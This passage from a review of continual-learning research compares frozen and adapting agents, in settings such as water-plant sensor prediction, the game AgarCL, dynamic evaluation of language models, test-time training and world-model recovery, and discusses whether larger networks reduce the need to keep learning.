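*GVFs in the Real World* (Janjua, Shah and colleagues, 2023) compared frozen and adapting agents on a year of data from a drinking-water plant. The plant reports 480 sensor values every second. The sensors can't measure many of the things that affect these values, such as the weather upstream, farming along the river or a fire in the town that suddenly draws a lot of water. The agents predicted the discounted sum of a sensor's future readings (γ = 0.99), which is a value function with the reading in place of the reward. Their network had about 723,000 weights, and its inputs included a fading average of each sensor's past readings, so even the frozen agent had some memory.

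Both agents started with the same weights, trained on recorded data. The adapting agent then made one temporal-difference update after every new reading. The frozen agent predicted well when it was trained on four days in November and tested on the following day. In a harder test, the agents trained on data from 1 to 23 November and ran on data from the first week of December. They received a reading only every ten seconds, so they had to predict about 1,000 seconds ahead instead of 100. At first, both agents' predictions of incoming water temperature and filter pressure were far off. The adapting agent soon corrected its errors, but the frozen agent did not.

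This is good evidence that an agent in a real plant benefits from learning while it operates, particularly when its training data are a week old. It is weak evidence about capacity, because the frozen agent's training data did not include December. A network of the same size might have predicted December well after training on several earlier winters. The tuning also favoured the adapting agent. Janjua and colleagues chose the starting weights by their error on the training data after 25,000 or more passes through it, which risks overfitting. They then chose the step size for online learning from 20 candidates by its results on a separate week. Only the adapting agent could correct poor starting weights.

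*The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that act, whereas the plant's agents only made predictions. It uses AgarCL, a version of the online game Agar.io. The agent steers a round cell through an arena, eats pellets and smaller cells, and avoids larger ones. Its reward is its change in mass. The game never resets. If another cell eats the agent, the agent starts again with a mass of 25 while the rest of the arena carries on.

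The rules of AgarCL stay the same, but the agent's growth changes what it experiences. A cell's speed is 100 / mass^0.439, which is about 24 at a mass of 25 and 4.8 at a mass of 1,000. The view also zooms out as the agent grows. A policy that works for a small, fast cell can therefore be useless for a large, slow one.

In the standard game, with eight computer-controlled opponents and 500 pellets, DQN, PPO and another standard algorithm, SAC, all failed to learn an effective policy in 160 million frames. Mohamed and colleagues therefore compared frozen and learning agents in an easier version, with 1,024 pellets that grow back five times as often. They froze PPO's policy after 32 million and 48 million steps and let it keep playing. The frozen policies performed adequately at first, but their performance then collapsed. With four opponents instead of eight, PPO learned to collect pellets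 and avoid the other cells, and freezing its policy did not cause a comparable drop in performance.

Varying the number of opponents is close to the ideal test, except that it changes the size of the world and leaves the agent unchanged. But fewer opponents also make the game safer, so the frozen policy may have survived because it had fewer chances to make a fatal mistake. A policy frozen after 32 million steps may also have little experience of the situations it reaches much later. Longer training could provide that experience without extra capacity. Mohamed and colleagues make no claim about capacity and attribute the apparent changes in the game partly to what the agent cannot see.

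A recurrent layer gives a PPO agent memory, which might make up for its limited sight. In six pellet-collecting games, adding one raised the score in two (in one case from 4,018 to 5,329), lowered it in two and made almost no difference in the other two. Adding memory therefore doesn't reliably help, although a frozen agent that had learned to use its memory well would be harder for the learning agent to beat.

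The learning agent is also a poor benchmark, because its failure to find a good policy is little evidence of whether it could have stored one. In the easier version, PPO's performance began to fall before 100 million frames even though it kept learning. Versions with continual backpropagation, ReDo or Shrink and Perturb, which shrinks the weights and adds noise, did not show this decline, so loss of plasticity may have held ordinary PPO back. But results with these remedies varied widely between runs, and none of the agents played well. Mohamed and colleagues suspect that the main obstacles are exploration and long delays between actions and their rewards.

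### Language models of different sizes

Researchers can vary size more easily with language models. In dynamic evaluation, a model updates its weights as it processes a text by taking gradient steps on what it has just seen. Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation*, used models with 150 million, 400 million and 1 billion weights. They trained the models on web pages, fine-tuned them on up to 10,000 books published before 1919, and tested them on 100 other books in a row, totaling about 11.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

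The loss for each token is the same logarithmic measure as in the Black and White problem. In a typical run, the frozen model's total loss was 26.73 million. The total was 1.3% lower for a model that kept adapting through all 100 books, and 2.0% lower for one that adapted but was reset to its original weights at the start of each book. The 2.0% reduction is like raising the typical probability of the correct token from 10.4% to 10.9%.

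The frozen models in this study could use the preceding 512 or 2,048 tokens as a working memory, which makes the comparison fairer than one between a tracker and a constant prediction. The adapting model usually needed a few thousand tokens to outperform the frozen model, and the version that never reset often did worse than the frozen model just after a new book began. The best agent in this test therefore combined a permanent solution with temporary changes, much like the permanent and transient value functions of Anand and Precup. Both methods needed information about when one task ended and the next began.

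Larger models had lower losses whether or not they adapted, but adapting helped at every size. Fine-tuning on more books reduced the benefit of adapting, which then levelled off above zero. The big world hypothesis predicts this result, but a model with unlimited weights might also have gained from adapting, because each book has its own characters, places and turns of phrase, and earlier training could not have taught the model a name that first appears in a new book. The researchers also report results for whichever of four learning rates did best on the test books, which slightly favours the adapting model.

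In *Specialization after Generalization*, Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues (2025) study test-time training, in which a model trains briefly for each prediction on examples similar to the input. In their image experiments, they largely remove the effect of new information by taking these examples from the data that the frozen classifier had already learned from. For each test picture, they find the 50 most similar training pictures, retrain only the network's last layer on them, classify the test picture and discard the changes.

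| Test | Frozen | Retrained for each picture | Retrained for one picture, used on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 98.6% | 99.0% | 36.4% |
| ImageNet photographs | 78.3% | 79.4% | 77.0% |

The last column averages ten of the temporary classifiers. They improved predictions near one picture but made them worse elsewhere, most severely for digits. Old data can help again only if the frozen model did not make full use of it the first time.

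Hübotter and colleagues' explanation is that the model is too small to represent all its concepts at once. Suppose the right answer is a weighted sum of d₁ concepts, only s of which are relevant to any one picture, and the network has d₂ features, far fewer than d₁. The concepts then have to share features. A fixed set of weights must give the right meaning to every concept, and changing a weight to correct one concept disturbs others. A temporary set only has to be right for the few concepts in the current neighbourhood.

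They construct an example in which the right answer is always 1 and the features are random mixtures of the concepts. The expected squared error of the best fixed weights is then

1 − d₂/d₁.

With 512 features and 4,096 concepts, this is 0.875, only a little better than the error of 1 from always answering 0. With local training on k examples whose labels have noise of variance σ², the error is at most a constant times

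σ² s log(d₁/s) / k,

provided that the number of features is at least of the order of s log d₁ and the examples really do share a few concepts. For s = 16, doubling the number of concepts from 4,096 to 8,192 raises this bound by only an eighth. The world can therefore grow very large before local training runs into trouble, as long as each situation stays simple.

Their measurements support this idea. They expressed the network's features for each ImageNet picture as a combination of 16 concepts, chosen from 4,096 candidates. About 180 different concepts were active in a typical neighbourhood of 50 pictures, but a temporary classifier limited to about 40 of them was as accurate as one that used all the network's features. The robot's straight line, which fits any two of the three rooms, is a small example of the same idea.

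The advantage of test-time training shrank as the models grew, for digits, photographs and text. In the test on text, the models adapted to 50 similar passages from the Pile, a large text collection. The frozen models had 0.5 to 32 billion weights, but the researchers could adapt only those with up to 7 billion on their graphics card. The advantage tended to grow slightly with more training pictures. Of the studies here, this one gives the clearest evidence that adaptation is useful when capacity is short and less needed as capacity grows.

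But the adapting models found similar passages by searching 1.3 terabytes of text, which a small agent would not have. That text is about 90 times the size of the model itself, since 7 billion weights take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each. Retraining on the 50 neighbours did better than letting them vote on the class, so access to similar examples was not enough by itself. Without text to search, a streaming agent can specialise only if its recent experience happens to resemble its present situation.

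Adapting kept its benefit as models grew in one study and lost some of it in the other. The studies covered different ranges of model size, and the benefit came from different sources. A bigger model can absorb more of its old training data, which leaves less for test-time training to recover, but no increase in size gives it the contents of a new book. An agent in the world needs adaptation both to recover what it could not retain and to learn what is new, and greater capacity reduces only the first need.

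### When a longer context does the same job

A language model can also adapt with frozen weights by keeping more of the text in its context, the tokens it can consult directly. Rannen-Triki and colleagues compared context windows of 512 and 2,048 tokens for the same amount of computation. For models trained only on web pages, the shorter window with weight updates gave better results. After enough fine-tuning on books, the longer window did better. Weight updates are therefore most useful when the text is unlike the training data, whereas a model already trained on similar text gains more from a longer context.

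Adapting lowered the loss in both cases. A short-window model that adapted could come close to a long-window model while storing less context, though it sometimes needed more computation. Similarly, some small adapting models matched or beat larger frozen ones for the same computation, but after more fine-tuning, more of the most efficient models were frozen.

The two kinds of memory also hold different things. Rannen-Triki and colleagues expect weights to be better at capturing style and topic, and context to be better at capturing details. Later measurements in *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) support this view. When Saka shortened the models' context, their accuracy fell on eight tests, including ones on legal texts and questions that combine several documents. Updating the weights on the full document recovered none of the loss. A few gradient steps on a contract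 may make legal phrases more probable without enabling the model to give a deadline stated on page 3.

Some models gain less from weight updates because another part of them already adapts. Saka tested hybrid models with 4 and 27 billion weights, in which some layers carry a matrix from one token to the next. These layers correct the matrix in proportion to its error, much as the tracker of the flipping target corrects its weight. Updating the ordinary weights as well improved these models' predictions by less than 1% at every learning rate. Diffusion language models, which fill in missing words in several places at once, gained 8% in one case and 17 to 20% in another.

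These results support the view that a tracker is a fixed rule with memory. A model with frozen weights may still contain a component that learns as it runs, so anyone who counts it as "frozen" in a comparison will underestimate what learning contributes. Designers can choose where to put that learning. A longer context is enough when the agent needs an exact detail that still fits in the window, and when it already knows how to interpret what it sees, but it doesn't help with anything older than the window.

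### What larger agents gain

Experiments in small worlds show what happens when capacity is no longer scarce. In *Harnessing Discrete Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Meyer, White and Machado (2023) trained world models on a million random steps in grid mazes to predict a compressed version of the next picture. The two main encodings they compared were a continuous code, which is a list of real numbers, and a discrete code, which consists of groups of on-off digits with exactly one "on" in each group.

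The researchers then let the models simulate 30 steps ahead and compared where the simulated and real agents ended up. With small models, discrete codes gave more accurate simulations, especially of rare events such as picking up a key. The difference disappeared as the models got wider, and beyond a certain size, models with either code reproduced the mazes almost perfectly.

Meyer and colleagues took the same discrete code and wrote each choice as a list of real numbers instead of on-off digits. The predictions became much worse, even though the information had not changed. Two networks with the same number of weights can therefore differ in how much of the world they model. This complicates the ideal experiment, because a frozen agent might overtake a learning one through a better format rather than extra weights.

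In another test, the agents had to adapt. The researchers rearranged one maze every 40,000 steps and another, in which the agent had to fetch a key, every 100,000 steps. They trained PPO on different codes and measured the average reward per layout:

| Code | Maze with walls | Maze with a key |
|---|---|---|
| Learned by PPO alone | 28 | 14 |
| Continuous | 382 | 866 |
| Continuous, with mostly zeros | 574 | 1,033 |
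| Discrete | 674 | 1,324 |

The discrete code helped agents recover faster after each change. It took longer to learn at the start, so Meyer and colleagues delayed PPO until all the codes were about equally accurate. Every agent kept learning, so the test doesn't compare adapting agents with frozen ones. A policy trained on thousands of layouts might have coped with new ones without further updates. The experimenters also changed the mazes themselves, so the environment's rules did not stay fixed.

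Larger networks can also learn more about their world than their rewards require. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, June 2026) introduced P-learning, a way to recover the world model implied by an agent's action values. P-learning takes those values as given and looks for an environment that satisfies the Bellman equation, the reverse of Q-learning, which looks for the values in a given environment.

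Suppose an action in a house is worth 0.9 to an agent heading for the kitchen and 0.81 to one heading for the bedroom, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. The hall is one step from both rooms, so entering it is worth 0.9 for either goal. The study is one step from the kitchen and two from the bedroom, so entering it is worth 0.9 for the kitchen goal and 0.81 for the bedroom goal. The action must therefore lead to the study. If the kitchen were the only goal, entering either the hall or the study would be worth 0.9, so the action's value couldn't distinguish them.

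Letcher and colleagues applied this to Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints. They trained the agent to bring its fingertip to four places. Its action values were rough, with a normalized squared error of 0.57, but the world model they recovered had an error of 0.00012. They then trained new policies entirely inside that model. These policies were almost optimal for reaching a more distant point, a particular pair of joint angles and a particular rotation speed, although the original rewards depended only on position.

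Letcher and colleagues also varied the depth and width of the network, with ten runs for each combination, following earlier evidence that larger networks help agents pursue many goals. Deeper and wider networks tended to earn more reward and contain better world models. The rank correlation between an agent's reward and its model's error was −0.98, where −1 would mean that higher reward always came with lower error. The models of more successful agents were also better for planning towards unseen goals.

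This supports the view that a large network can find compact regularities and reuse them. But the complete state of Reacher is only four numbers (two angles and two speeds), and the agent sees all of them. Two layers of 512 units are connected by over 260,000 weights. These agents are overparameterized, so the experiment shows how such agents benefit from size, but not what happens when the environment is far larger than the network.

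Their theory is slightly more encouraging for big worlds. If the rules are random and any action could lead anywhere, recovering them takes at least as many goals as there are states. If each action can lead to at most N states, 2N − 1 typical goals are enough. A robot that can reach at most ten positions in one step would need 19 goals, however large the building. But this guarantee requires exact action values for the whole building, which a limited agent lacks. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state.

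Agreement between agents is weak evidence that they model their environment accurately. In MountainCar, a task about driving a car with a weak engine up a hill, one agent trained on goals for its position and another on goals for its speed. The models recovered from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the real dynamics, so they apparently shared the same errors.

### Whether returns diminish

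In all the small worlds, making an agent larger brings smaller and smaller gains, because an agent cannot improve on a perfect model or a perfect score. In Meyer and colleagues' mazes, the gains shrank within the range of sizes they tested. The correlations from Reacher don't measure how much each extra layer contributed, so they cannot show at what size the gains would stop.

The choice between freezing and learning depends on how quickly the gap between the two agents closes as they grow. Hübotter and colleagues found that the gap shrinks with size but didn't establish a general law. Suppose it is proportional to 1/Cᵏ, where C is the number of weights. Cutting the gap to a tenth would take ten times as many weights if k = 1, and a hundred times as many if k = ½. Learning at every step takes about three times as much computation as prediction alone. Even if a large enough frozen agent would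 do as well, adapting a small one could take far less computation.

The following comparison shows how near the studies come to the test:

| Study | Several sizes | Frozen against adapting | Agent acts | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janjua and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Frozen agent never saw December |
| Mohamed and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Agents that kept learning also declined |
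| Rannen-Triki and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Each book contains new information |
| Hübotter and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Adapting models search a huge store of data |
| Meyer and colleagues | Yes, for prediction | No | Yes, in a separate test | Experimenters changed the mazes |
| Letcher and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | The world is small and fully visible |

None of the six combines all three features. The 2007 Go experiment did, but its tracking agent also searched ahead. AgarCL could fill the gap, but one run of SAC in the standard game took more than seven days on a single machine. Testing five network sizes under three conditions (frozen, learning normally, and learning with continual backpropagation), with ten repetitions of each, would take 150 runs, or over 1,000 machine-days before any tuning. Researchers would first need an algorithm that learns to play the standard game,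 because otherwise they would be measuring how agents of different sizes fail to explore.
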